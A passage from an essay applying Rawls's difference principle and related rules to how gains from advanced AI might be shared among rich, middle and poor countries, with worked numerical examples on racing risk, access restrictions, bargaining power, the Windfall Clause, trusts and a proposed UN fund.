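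The odds can also change quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a toy calculation with two economies on the same accelerating growth path, one of them a single period ahead. After one period, the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's, and after two periods about 150 times. If countries wait for better information, the leader may learn that it no longer has a reason to agree.

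Each side gets 15 only if the winner keeps the promise. If it might break the promise, the loser's expected position falls between 10 and 15, and the promise must be more than 80% reliable for shared P to beat Q ex post. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might help, for instance with "treaty bots", third-party systems that enforce an agreement in a way both sides can check, though nobody can count on these yet.

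It also assumes that nothing is lost in sharing. If a third of what the winner sends is lost, the best equal result is 14 each and the advantage over Q disappears. Pooling could also weaken the incentive to succeed. *Egalitarianism, option luck* reports an argument from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that nobody would gamble if winners had to share with losers. Investors in AI would presumably still invest if they kept part of the gains, but the total might be less than 30.

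On the other hand, sharing could make the total larger by reducing the pressure to race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers have a strong reason to release a very powerful system early when the winner takes everything. If they share the profits equally, they have no reason to rush ahead of a rival, and they weigh the likely profits against the risk that the system is unsafe. The paper suggests achieving this through a windfall clause, a promise to redistribute exceptional gains.

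Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the racing between labs comes from the prize. In his model, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69. The labs race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and does not present it as a forecast, so these figures show only that the effect could be large. A promise to share money would still leave labs and governments competing for influence and military power.

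The case for sharing also depends on whether we judge policies by expected benefits or by final outcomes. With even odds, each country expects 15 from P whether or not they share. Sharing therefore has no benefit under the ex ante difference principle, and any cost would count against it. Sharing has an advantage only if we use the ex post rule, the odds are unequal, or the countries themselves dislike risk.

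### When every policy could end in the same disaster

Sharing helps when somebody wins, but in Gan's model a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys every lab's stakes and leaves nothing to share. The next two policies risk such a catastrophe.

| Policy | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R | (0, 0) | (20, 30) |
| S | (0, 0) | (12, 90) |

Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities might use maximin both for distribution and for choice under uncertainty, although Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called these "two very different things". They would then rank policies by the lowest position that anyone could have in any outcome. That position is 0 under both R and S, so the plain version ranks them equally. The lexical version compares all four positions from lowest to highest: 0, 0, 20, 30 for R and 0, 0, 12, 90 for S. It selects R because the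 third-lowest position is 20 under R and only 12 under S.

Ties like this are worse than the tie between A and B. A third policy that gave the countries 0 each in the bad outcome and 5 each in the good one would also tie with R, although R gives both countries far more in the good outcome. The plain difference principle ranks every change that helps everybody as an improvement when the outcome is certain, but worst-case reasoning fails to do so when all policies share a disaster.

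It also ignores how likely the disaster is. In Gan's main calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the labs race and 4.1% under the common rule, but the worst case is the same. Suppose that in the good outcome racing gives (20, 31) and the common rule gives (20, 30). The plain version ranks them equally. If we list only "disaster" and "no disaster", the lexical version ranks racing higher because of one extra point. If we add a separate outcome in which racing leads to disaster and the common rule doesn't, it ranks the common rule higher. This tie-break is a poor guide to risks of this size because it depends so heavily on how we list the possibilities.

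Mongin and Pivato consider this kind of worst-case scoring too crude when society can estimate probabilities. Using probabilities breaks the tie between R and S. If the good and bad outcomes are equally likely under both policies, Country 1 can expect 10 from R and 6 from S. Country 1 is never better off than Country 2, so the ex post scores are also 10 and 6, and both versions of the difference principle choose R. If the good outcome were 90% likely under S but still 50% likely under R, S would score higher, at 10.8 to R's 10.

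Under weighted priority, the ranking depends on the weights. Atkinson's functions have no finite value at 0 when e is 1 or more, but if the chance of disaster is the same under both policies, we can compare the good outcomes alone. S is better at e = 1, and R is better at e = 2.

Ties between expected positions are rare, because the probabilities and gains must balance exactly. Schemes A and B both leave Low at 12. If the extra growth under B has a 1% chance of giving Low one more point, Low's expected position under B is 12.01, and the plain difference principle ranks B above A without a tie-break. If the growth instead has a 1% chance of taking a point from Low, the expected position is 11.99, and both versions of the principle select A.

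Economists cannot estimate effects on the poorest countries that precisely. When officials have no evidence that B would help or harm Low, their best estimate for Low is 12 under either scheme, so the schemes tie again.

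## When would the two versions give different advice about AI benefits?

Officials who face this tie should ask whether some of High's gain could reach Low. A levy on High under B breaks the tie with A, even if most of the levy is lost. If officials take 40 points from High and lose nine-tenths of them, Low still gets 4, so both versions of the difference principle choose B with the levy.

But officials could also put a levy on High under A, and that can bring the tie back. If Low could use any amount of help, B would win because High has more to give. Suppose instead that Low can use only 3 points, because it has few working banks or clinics, and that no points are lost in the transfer. After the levy, A gives 15, 30 and 67, and B gives 15, 45 and 117. Low has 15 either way, so the plain version ranks the two equally and the lexical version prefers B. The two versions can therefore disagree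 only over gains that can't be passed down to the worst-off, including any left over once Low has all the help it can use.

### Money and cheap access

Money is the easiest benefit to pass on. GovAI notes that recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else, so they may value it more than computing power or software worth the same amount.

Aid from High to Low would break the tie if it were set as a share of national income, but not if it were a fixed sum, because Low would then get the same amount under either scheme. The UN's target for developed countries is 0.7% of national income. If we treat the index as income and High sends that share to Low without losses, Low has 12.49 under A and 12.84 under B, so both versions favor B. Any fixed share, however small, has the same effect, because Low's position then rises whenever High's does. A law requiring such a share would make Rawls's assumption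 of close-knitness hold between High and Low.

According to GovAI, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN aid target in 2023. Governments choose how much aid to give, so a government can't cite its own reluctance as proof that its gains won't transfer. But an official who negotiates over AI and has no say over the aid budget must take that budget as given, so she does face a real tie.

Access to AI models is also fairly easy to pass on, because software costs little to copy. By early 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Llama 2. Price is the main obstacle. GovAI calculated that a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, though the cost of running a given model was falling quickly. Poorer users also get the newest models later.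 When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave no access to people on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A subsidy could close these gaps, so cheap access works much like money, and both versions favour extending it to Low.

### Capabilities that developers hold back

Some AI capabilities are available to only a few users for security reasons. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capabilities as "Critical", meaning that in the right circumstances it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step (TechRadar, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers (Fried 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).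 In November it announced a specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and invited organisations to apply through Daybreak, its programme for vetted users.

Its rival Anthropic had done something similar in April 2026, when it kept its Mythos Preview model from general release and shared it with firms that maintain critical software (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026, *When AI Agents Attack*). In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries.

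Giving everybody such a tool would be a bad way to help Low. GovAI warns that the harm from misuse would cross borders and could be greater in poorer countries, which have fewer resources to respond. If open release took Low from 12 to 11, both versions would reject it, however much Middle and High gained.

People without access to the tool may still benefit from it. Vetted organisations get early access so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. A nurse in Low whose phone receives the repaired software is safer, though she will never use Mythos. If her phone is too old for updates, she gains nothing directly, but a government could tax the profits from the tool and send her some of the money. So a capability too dangerous to share widely need not produce a tie. The two versions disagree only when neither the repairs nor the money would reach Low, and Low is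 no less safe than before.

### Uses that need electricity, computing power or trained staff

Other gains don't spread because people lack what they need to use them. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* gives these figures, which date from before 2025.

| Countries by income | People with Internet access | Fixed broadband as a share of monthly income per person |
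|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 31% |
| Lower-middle | 52% | 8% |
| Upper-middle | 80% | 3% |
| High | 93% | 1% |

Much of this gap is due to cost. ICTworks' *Small Models and Smartphones Beat Sovereign AI GPU Clusters* cites figures from the mobile industry body GSMA showing that the share of Africans without mobile coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024. But only 24% owned a smartphone, against 56% worldwide. A typical entry-level phone cost $39, which was 87% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of the population. A good enough phone can run a small AI model without a data centre, but most African mobile Internet users don't yet have such a phone.

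People with basic phones could use a chatbot by text message. According to the Center for Global Development, 63% of Africans own a mobile phone, but only 37% use the Internet. The technology is simple, but phone companies' high charges for text messages would make the service prohibitively expensive. A donor could pay for phones or negotiate a lower price for messages, so these obstacles don't lead the two versions to give different advice.

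Electricity and trained staff take longer to provide. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* calls energy a "hidden constraint" on AI infrastructure, and CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* argues that many governments can't quickly get the money and expertise they need for upgrades. Computing power is also of little use without people trained to work with it, and they often leave. According to GovAI, only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were still there in 2022.

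Building a data centre in Low could even make Low worse off. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that some housing developers in West London heard they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, partly because data centres had taken up grid capacity. In a country with regular power cuts, a new data centre could leave clinics and homes with less electricity.

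However, poor countries can benefit from AI without having their own AI industry. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that most have little money for one but can adopt existing AI technologies. Most of these obstacles delay the benefits rather than prevent them, so the two versions disagree mainly about what to allow in the meantime.

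The two versions disagree in the following case. A firm in High has built software that finds tumours in hospital scans, and offers free copies to anyone. Middle's hospitals have scanners, reliable power and radiographers, so Middle's position rises from 30 to 36. Low's clinics have none of these, so Low stays at 12.

| Option | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the software | 12 | 30 | 70 |
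| Let Middle use it | 12 | 36 | 70 |

There are no profits to tax and Low has no use for a copy, so the plain version ranks the options equally. The lexical version favours letting Middle use the software, and the forbidding reading rules this out.

The two versions disagree in this case only because the copies take nothing away from Low. Suppose Middle's hospitals needed a team of engineers for a year, and the same team could have wired clinics in Low and raised it to 12.5. Both versions would then send the engineers to Low. Weighted priority would send them to Middle at e = 2, because Middle's gain is 12 times as large, and to Low at e = 3. Real programmes nearly always use staff or money that could have gone elsewhere, so a choice that seems to make no difference to the worst-off often uses resources that could have helped them.

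### Gains that travel through trade

Even without a levy or an aid budget, High's gains can change Low's position through trade, possibly for the worse. The Center for Global Development warns that automated factories could let rich countries make cheaply at home what they now buy from low-wage countries, and cites estimates that Bangladesh could lose as many as 60% of its garment jobs to automation by 2030. United Nations University's *Algorithm divide why developing nations risk being left behind forever* argues more generally that AI is moving the advantage in trade from labour to data and digital infrastructure, which the dominant economies already have. These are predictions, and the garment figure is the top of a range. But if B left Low even a tenth of a point worse off through lost exports, both versions would choose A unless High made up the loss.

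Trade can also break chain connection, Rawls's assumption that when gains at the top help the bottom, they also help everyone in between. The Philippines and India built large call-centre industries, and AI could take over much of that work. If the same technology gives farmers in Low free advice in their own language, the groups might go from 12, 30 and 70 to 12.5, 28 and 80. This counts as an improvement under both versions because Low gains, even though workers in Middle end up worse off.

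Trade links most countries, so gains in High will rarely leave a whole country exactly as well off as before. Exact ties are more plausible for groups that take little part in markets, such as villages that grow their own food and sell little of it.

### When a lead brings power

Low's income can stay the same while its position gets worse. If High has the only AI systems that matter, it can set the terms on which others use them and ask for something in return. This objection to B applies even if nobody in Low envies High or knows how rich it is.

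Access to AI can disappear quickly. According to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The order came without notice, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* describes a South African start-up whose 275 AI agents stopped working over a weekend.

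The government lifted the order on July 1. Fable 5 had been public for barely a week when the order came, so few institutions depended on it and the damage was small. But the Atlantic Council points out that African governments had no part in the decision and have little AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with.

Governments can use other technologies in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *What middle powers risk when AI goes to war* reports that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. It says this left the rest of the world with fewer ways to check what was happening. GovAI expects that leading AI states may use their control to win concessions, as countries with oil do. It adds that a country that plans around shared benefits and then loses them may be more vulnerable than before it had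 them.

Bargaining power is relative, so when two countries negotiate a mining contract, the one that can more easily walk away gets better terms. If AI makes High less dependent on Low's minerals, Low's terms get worse even though its mines are unchanged.

We can include this in the index. Suppose that for each point a group is behind High, it loses a hundredth of a point through weaker bargaining, lower security and less political influence.

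| Scheme | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, counting power | 11.42 | 29.6 | 70 |
| B, counting power | 10.92 | 44.25 | 120 |

Low trails High by 58 points under A and by 108 under B. If Low loses a hundredth of a point for each point of the gap, it ends up half a point worse off under B than under A. B therefore harms the worst-off and is no longer a weak Pareto improvement, so both versions choose A. The figure of a hundredth is invented, but any rate above zero gives the same result, because Low had 12 under both schemes before we counted power. Weighted priority is less sensitive to this loss, and at e = 2 it still favours B until Low loses about 0.03 for each point of the gap.

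Counting power is consistent with Rawls, whose difference principle covers positions of authority as well as income. It also weakens the case for the forbidding reading, which appeals to people largely because it seems wrong for High to gain so much while Low gains nothing. If High's lead harms Low, the plain and lexical versions already reject B because of that harm. If the gain gives nobody power over Low, as with the hospital software, the forbidding reading still rejects it, even though there is no harm to justify doing so.

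Its defenders could reply that power is hard to measure and that a ban is safer than an index. This is a fair reason to make High prove that a larger lead won't weaken Low, but it doesn't show that harmless gains are unjust.

The opposite risk is that anyone who dislikes a gain could claim that it brings power, so they should have to explain how. Whether it does depends on what else Low could use. In the 1990s the US classified strong encryption as a munition, so foreign customers got deliberately weakened products. The Atlantic Council credits the end of those controls to open-source alternatives, pressure from Europe and commercial demand. Openly released AI models could play a similar part, since it is hard to take back a model that people have already downloaded.

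But Marciniak argues that open models still leave their users dependent on advanced chips and large cloud providers. Chinese suppliers are an alternative, though the Atlantic Council describes this as a choice between two foreign dependencies. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column in Business Standard, cites reports that Beijing was also considering limits on exports of its best models.

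The two versions stop disagreeing about the restricted cyber tools once we count how High's power affects Low. Suppose that only organisations in Middle and High get access, which moves the groups from 12, 30 and 70 to 12, 33 and 90. If we leave power out, the plain version ranks the two outcomes equally and the lexical version favours giving access. If Low loses a hundredth of a point for each point by which High is ahead of it, Low falls from 11.42 to 11.22, and both versions reject the restricted release. But if software repairs reach phones in Low and are worth at least 0.2 points there, Low comes out ahead and both versions accept the release. The remaining question is whether the repairs help Low more than High's new power hurts it.

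### Explaining a refusal to Middle

Refusing B also takes 15 points from Middle, which may be poor too. About half the population of a lower-middle-income country has Internet access, so many people there could use an AI health service years before most people in a low-income country. Suppose a hospital in Middle could have caught a child's tumour with the free software. Officials would have to tell the child's mother that they refused it because villages in another country have no electricity, even though the refusal did nothing for those villages. She might accept a sacrifice that helped somebody poorer, but it is hard to see why she should accept this one.

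The argument from power doesn't justify the refusal either, because hospital software gives Middle no power over Low. The argument does count against High's larger lead, so we should ask whether Middle can have its 15 points without High getting its 50. A scheme like that would give the groups 12, 45 and 70. If we count power, Low has 11.42, as under A, and Middle has 44.75. The plain version ranks this scheme equally with A, and the lexical version ranks it higher. So the two versions disagree again once we separate Middle's gain from High's.

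Sometimes we can't separate Middle's gain from High's, because High will supply Middle only if it keeps the profits and the lead. Both versions then reject B because it would leave Low half a point worse off, even though Middle would gain nearly 15 points.

Depending on High is also a risk for Middle. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that High cuts off the service, which would leave Middle at 25, below where it started, because its hospitals have stopped training specialists. Middle's expected score is then 43 points, still far more than 30.

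Its people may have other reasons to refuse, such as wanting to keep control of their hospitals. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle powers as anxious about their security as AI advances, and stronger when they work together. They should be able to weigh these concerns for themselves, but they have often been absent when others set the rules. Gruver-Barr and LaForge pointed out in *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023) that most discussion of AI regulation then took place in countries with a combined 1.3 billion people, while the other 6.7 billion got little attention.

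## What do proposals for sharing AI gains offer the worst-off?

Several groups have drafted plans for sharing the gains from AI. We can judge each plan by whether it improves the position of the worst-off as much as it could, whether it passes up gains to other people that would harm no one, and whether it binds anyone before the winners are known, while promises are still easy to make.

### The Windfall Clause

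O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if they ever earn a windfall, defined as an annual profit of at least 1% of the world's total output. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%.

The rates rise in steps, like income tax rates. O'Keefe and colleagues offer them only as an illustration, and apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

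| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would give away $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. It would keep at least half of any extra dollar it earned, so it would still have a reason to pursue gains that harm nobody.

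If the 20% rate were raised to 50%, the company would owe about $1,184 billion, and the fund would receive more unless the higher rate cut the company's profit by 28% or more. Under either version of the difference principle, the rate should keep rising for as long as this helps the worst-off. Increases may stop helping them before the payment peaks, because a company that earns less may also produce fewer medicines and cheap services. O'Keefe and colleagues, however, kept the rates low because companies have to agree to sign, and those that do must still be able to compete with those that don't.

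The promise is cheap only if companies make it early, while large profits are still unlikely. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) wanted it in force before any company has "a serious prospect" of such profits. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion every year from 2060. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $649 million today. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year in the same dollars. At a 50% chance, the promise would cost about $32 billion.

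Delay could also create a legal problem. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, whose courts allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should assess a gift by its expected cost on the day of signing, which would make an early promise lawful even if the eventual payment is very large. Shareholders would have a better case against a company that signed when it was already likely to win.

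As of late 2026, no company seems to have signed the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking", but also said they were not very confident that companies ought to adopt the Clause.

### Spending the payment under four rules

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive the money. They ask whether every country should get the same amount, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner.

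A hypothetical example shows what the worst-off would receive under these rules. Three groups have the lowest incomes in the world, and everyone else has at least $3,000 a year. The example uses income as a proxy for advantage.

| Group | People | Income per person | Cost of delivering $1 of help | Most help each person can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 100 million | $600 | $5 | $200 |
| Poor | 600 million | $1,000 | $1 | No limit |
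| Near-poor | 1 billion | $1,500 | $1 | No limit |

Remote villages have no banks, phone signal or good roads, so the fund has to carry in food and medicine. It can't usefully deliver more than $200 worth a year to each person. People in the other groups receive cash on their phones.

| Rule | Remote | Poor | Near-poor | Money the rule does not assign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference principle | $800 | $1,000 or more | $1,500 or more | $388 billion |
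| Lexical difference principle | $800 | $1,555 | $1,555 | None |
| Weighted priority, e = 1 | $600 | $1,618 | $1,618 | None |
| Weighted priority, e = 2 | $708 | $1,584 | $1,584 | None |
| Floor of $1,100, then a simple sum | $800 | $1,100 or more | $1,500 or more | $328 billion |

Under the plain difference principle, the fund spends $100 billion to bring Remote up to $800. Further spending can't raise the lowest position, so the principle doesn't determine how to use the other $388 billion. The fund could give it to Poor or return it to the company's shareholders.

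Under the lexical version, the fund next raises Poor until it catches up with Near-poor, then raises both together. The tie-break is worth up to $555 a year to each person in Poor, more than half their present income.

Weighted priority at e = 1 gives Remote nothing, because a dollar that buys 20 cents of help for someone on $600 does less good than a dollar for someone on $1,600. Remote gets some help once e is above about 1.6, and above about 2.4 the result is the same as under the lexical version.

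The floor is roughly $3 a day, or $1,100 a year. Helping Remote and lifting Poor to the floor costs $160 billion. After that, a simple sum counts a dollar equally whoever gets it, so returning the rest to shareholders would again be as good as any other use. Giving more weight to gains for worse-off people above the floor would avoid this, and would lead to the lexical result.

The rules give different results only because help for Remote is costly and limited. If every dollar reached recipients in full and they could use any amount, the plain, lexical and weighted rules would all direct money to the poorest first until the three groups had about $1,558 each.

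### From the Clause to a Windfall Trust

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three bodies that could hand out the money. One would have experts make grants to whatever projects improve welfare most. Another would pay teams to apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and other problems. The third, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary.

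Dividing $488 billion equally among eight billion people gives each person about $61. In Remote, $61 buys only $12 of help, so people there end up with $612 when they could have had $800. An equal dividend leaves no money unused and is easy to explain, but it does little for the worst-off.

Later plans for the Trust changed this. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that belongs to all of humanity and pays the most economically vulnerable first, to build an income floor for everyone. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* summarizes a talk by Anna Yelizarova, who helped develop the idea, and describes "a steadily rising income floor". This differs from the floor in the table, which is fixed, and is close to the lexical version, as long as the Trust moves on to the next group when it can do no more for the poorest.

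Paying the poorest first may reduce political support. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people in richer countries to object if they get nothing, and suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. If the fund distributed half its money that way and spent the other half on the poorest first, people in Poor would have about $1,270 each instead of $1,555. The smaller amount may be worth accepting if the alternative is no fund.

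So far the Trust has no windfall to distribute. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* still argues for a global dividend, but the organisation now called the Windfall Trust advises governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* describes plans to help individual countries prepare for economic disruption.

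### Companies that already hold money for the public

The closest thing to a windfall promise in force may be OpenAI's. According to AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Foundation Commits $250M to AI Economic Transition Work* (2026), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth $130 billion. The Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion. If OpenAI earned the $5 trillion and the Foundation still held 26%, its share of the profit would be $1.3 trillion, more than twice the Clause's payment. New investors would probably have diluted the stake by then.

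The stake takes effect early and has no threshold, but it doesn't commit the Foundation to the worst-off. In May 2026 the Foundation set aside $250 million to improve people's economic prospects in an age of AI. Jobbi's *openai foundation commits 250 million to economic futures initiative* lists possible uses such as job-search help and insurance against lost wages. These would help a translator who loses her job far more than a farmer who never had a wage. The money may also pay for research on windfall taxes and public wealth funds, which could do more for the poor if governments adopted them.

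Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary. Unlike an American charitable foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns.

### Incentives, rivals and enforcement

If companies expect to give away their largest profits, they may invest less in AI. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are so unlikely that they barely affect a company's plans, and that a company would sign only if it expected to benefit, for instance by attracting staff or discouraging governments from seizing its assets. They add that weaker incentives could be good when the public bears many of the risks of innovation. The first reply is weaker the more likely the windfall becomes.

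For the worst-off, rivals that don't sign the Clause are a bigger problem. Suppose two companies are equally likely to earn the $5 trillion and only one has signed. The expected payment to the fund is then $244 billion. If investors prefer the other company and the signatory's chance falls to one in four, the expected payment falls to $122 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories pay in non-voting shares, so that new investors could buy another class of shares with a prior claim on the windfall. This would protect new investors by reducing what the fund might get. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if bad incentives prove unavoidable.

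A signatory could also try to avoid its obligation by booking its profits in a subsidiary or selling its best AI to a company that hasn't signed. The contract can count all subsidiaries' profits together. Selling the AI at a fair price gains the shareholders nothing, because the price counts as profit.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning raise the harder objection that the Clause takes effect only when one company has become extraordinarily powerful, and that such a company might overturn or ignore the contract. They also think governments would probably break up or nationalise the company first, as the US broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at under 2% of American output.

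They say in one place that a company with profits of 10% of world output would give up about 1.81% of those profits, but the rates imply 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the profits. Their argument about power still holds, since the company would keep about 82%.

As defences, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could give the recipients a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court, and could make the company pay the recipients' legal fees. They admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law. Taxation has stronger enforcement behind it, but a government would spend most of the revenue at home, and poor countries can't tax a company that is based elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause.

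### Resources, access and proceeds

In their 2025 report, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and their co-authors at GovAI also divide the options into resources, access and money.

| What is shared | Examples | Who would have to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training for specialists | Governments and companies that have them |
| Access to AI systems | Apps, connections for software developers, open models | AI developers |
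| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a development fund | Companies, or governments through taxes |

Only money could help Remote directly. But a country that receives only money gains little control over the technology, and self-determination is one of the main reasons GovAI gives for sharing.

GovAI identifies five problems with sharing AI's benefits. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, making deliberate sharing redundant. The parties may have too little reason to agree. Sharing may spread dangerous capabilities or intensify the race between developers. Leading states may put their rivalry first, as they do when they restrict exports of advanced chips. They may also use shared benefits to coerce the countries that receive them.

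Redundancy matters because the money could have gone elsewhere. If the market is about to bring cheap chatbots to Near-poor, subsidizing them speeds their arrival by a year or two at most, while the same money could feed people in Remote.

Security risks can wipe out the gain. Suppose a shared model adds $50 a year to the income of each person in Poor, but also brings a one in ten chance each year that criminals will use it to steal $500 from each of them. The expected gain is zero, and anyone who dislikes risk would turn the model down. GovAI proposes starting with promising, low-risk forms of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications aimed at the Sustainable Development Goals. More ambitious sharing can wait until governments, including those of the recipient countries, have discussed it. This order also suits the worst-off, most of whom can't use advanced models yet.

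Leading states could also use their leverage for good by offering benefits to countries that follow safety rules, which might reduce dangers that everyone shares. But when a government refuses the rules, its people, including the poorest, lose the benefits. Providers could limit the harm by attaching conditions to advanced systems and computing power but not to basic help. They could also favour forms of help that are hard to take back, such as trained staff and mobile phone masts.

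None of these options binds anyone yet. GovAI hoped that governments could use the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to work out terms. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a UN-backed network for building AI skills and capacity launched there around the same time. According to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*, the dialogue is meant to shape future governance, not to produce a binding treaty. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

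### A United Nations fund

News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reports a more definite proposal. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, but the report includes no details of who would pay. The fund still seems to be only a proposal.

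Because the fund wouldn't depend on anyone's future profits, it could start before the winners are known. It would also leave gains elsewhere untouched. Its weakness is that it is small. GovAI counts nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, and $3 billion would give each of them a single payment of about $4, so the fund could help them only by paying for things that many people use for years.

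It could also miss them, because a fund that picked the projects most likely to succeed would tend to pass over places without universities or reliable electricity. In November 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI concluded that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits, as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports. It found large gaps in how well AI works in many languages, and safety protections that users can bypass more easily in some of them. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation example in which leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba, a major West African language.

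A farmer who can't read can't use a spoken advice service that fails this often. Recording Yoruba speech and testing systems on it might therefore help her more than another data centre would. The UN panel found documented benefits from AI tools built for particular tasks in health and agriculture, which suggests that a small fund could achieve something if it chose its projects carefully.

### Spreading ownership and capacity early

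Huang and Manning argue for "predistribution", which means spreading ownership, skills and infrastructure before AI concentrates wealth, so that there is less to redistribute later. Their suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing power, and rewards for developing AI for education, health and farming. They also want public investment in digital infrastructure and in tools that extend what workers can do. They present these ideas as starting points and as a complement to redistribution.

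Some proposals do little for the worst-off. Encouraging AI companies to list on the stock market lets more people buy shares, but a family on $600 a year has nothing to invest. A public fund that held shares on everyone's behalf would reach poorer people.

Infrastructure could do far more. Suppose that early spending on roads, phone masts and clinics cuts the cost of delivering $1 of help to Remote from $5 to $2, and removes the limit on how much people there can use. When the $488 billion arrives, the fund can raise incomes in all three groups to about $1,500, whereas Remote would otherwise have reached $800. The plain and lexical versions would then allocate every dollar the same way. Even under weighted priority at e = 1, which gave Remote nothing before, people there would reach about $797.

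Someone has to fund the early spending, but it would be worthwhile even if no company ever earned a windfall. It also avoids the problem of enforcing a contract against a very powerful company, since nobody can easily take back a road or a nurse's training.

One of the suggestions could delay benefits to some people without helping the worst-off. Huang and Manning want developers to ensure that a new model works in many languages before they release it. If a Yoruba version takes a year longer than the English one, English speakers wait a year and Yoruba speakers get nothing sooner. This delay is compatible with the plain difference principle but violates the lexical version. The requirement makes sense if it speeds up the Yoruba version, and a developer that can't sell in English until both versions are ready will probably hire more Yoruba speakers. A deadline after release, with a penalty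 for missing it, might create much of the same pressure without making English speakers wait.

### Keeping the money from the powerful

Any of these plans could end up enriching the people who run it. Suppose that officials steal half of the cash meant for Poor, while payments to Near-poor arrive in full. Under the lexical version, the fund still helps Remote and then Poor, who reach about $1,323, and the officials steal $194 billion. Under weighted priority at e = 1, if we ignore the officials' gains, the fund sends everything to Near-poor and nothing to the two poorest groups.

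Preventing the theft would be better. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring several managers to approve each grant, barring anyone from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country, and limiting how much any one country can receive. Another safeguard is to give an outside party the right to sue managers who misuse the money. The Trust could also have branches in several countries and cut off any that became corrupt.

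Some of these protections disadvantage the worst-off. A limit on payments to each country would restrict aid most where the poorest people are concentrated, though O'Keefe and colleagues would let a large majority of managers waive it in urgent cases. Direct payments to people's phones would bypass many officials, but they can't reach Remote, where the fund depends on whoever controls the roads and warehouses.
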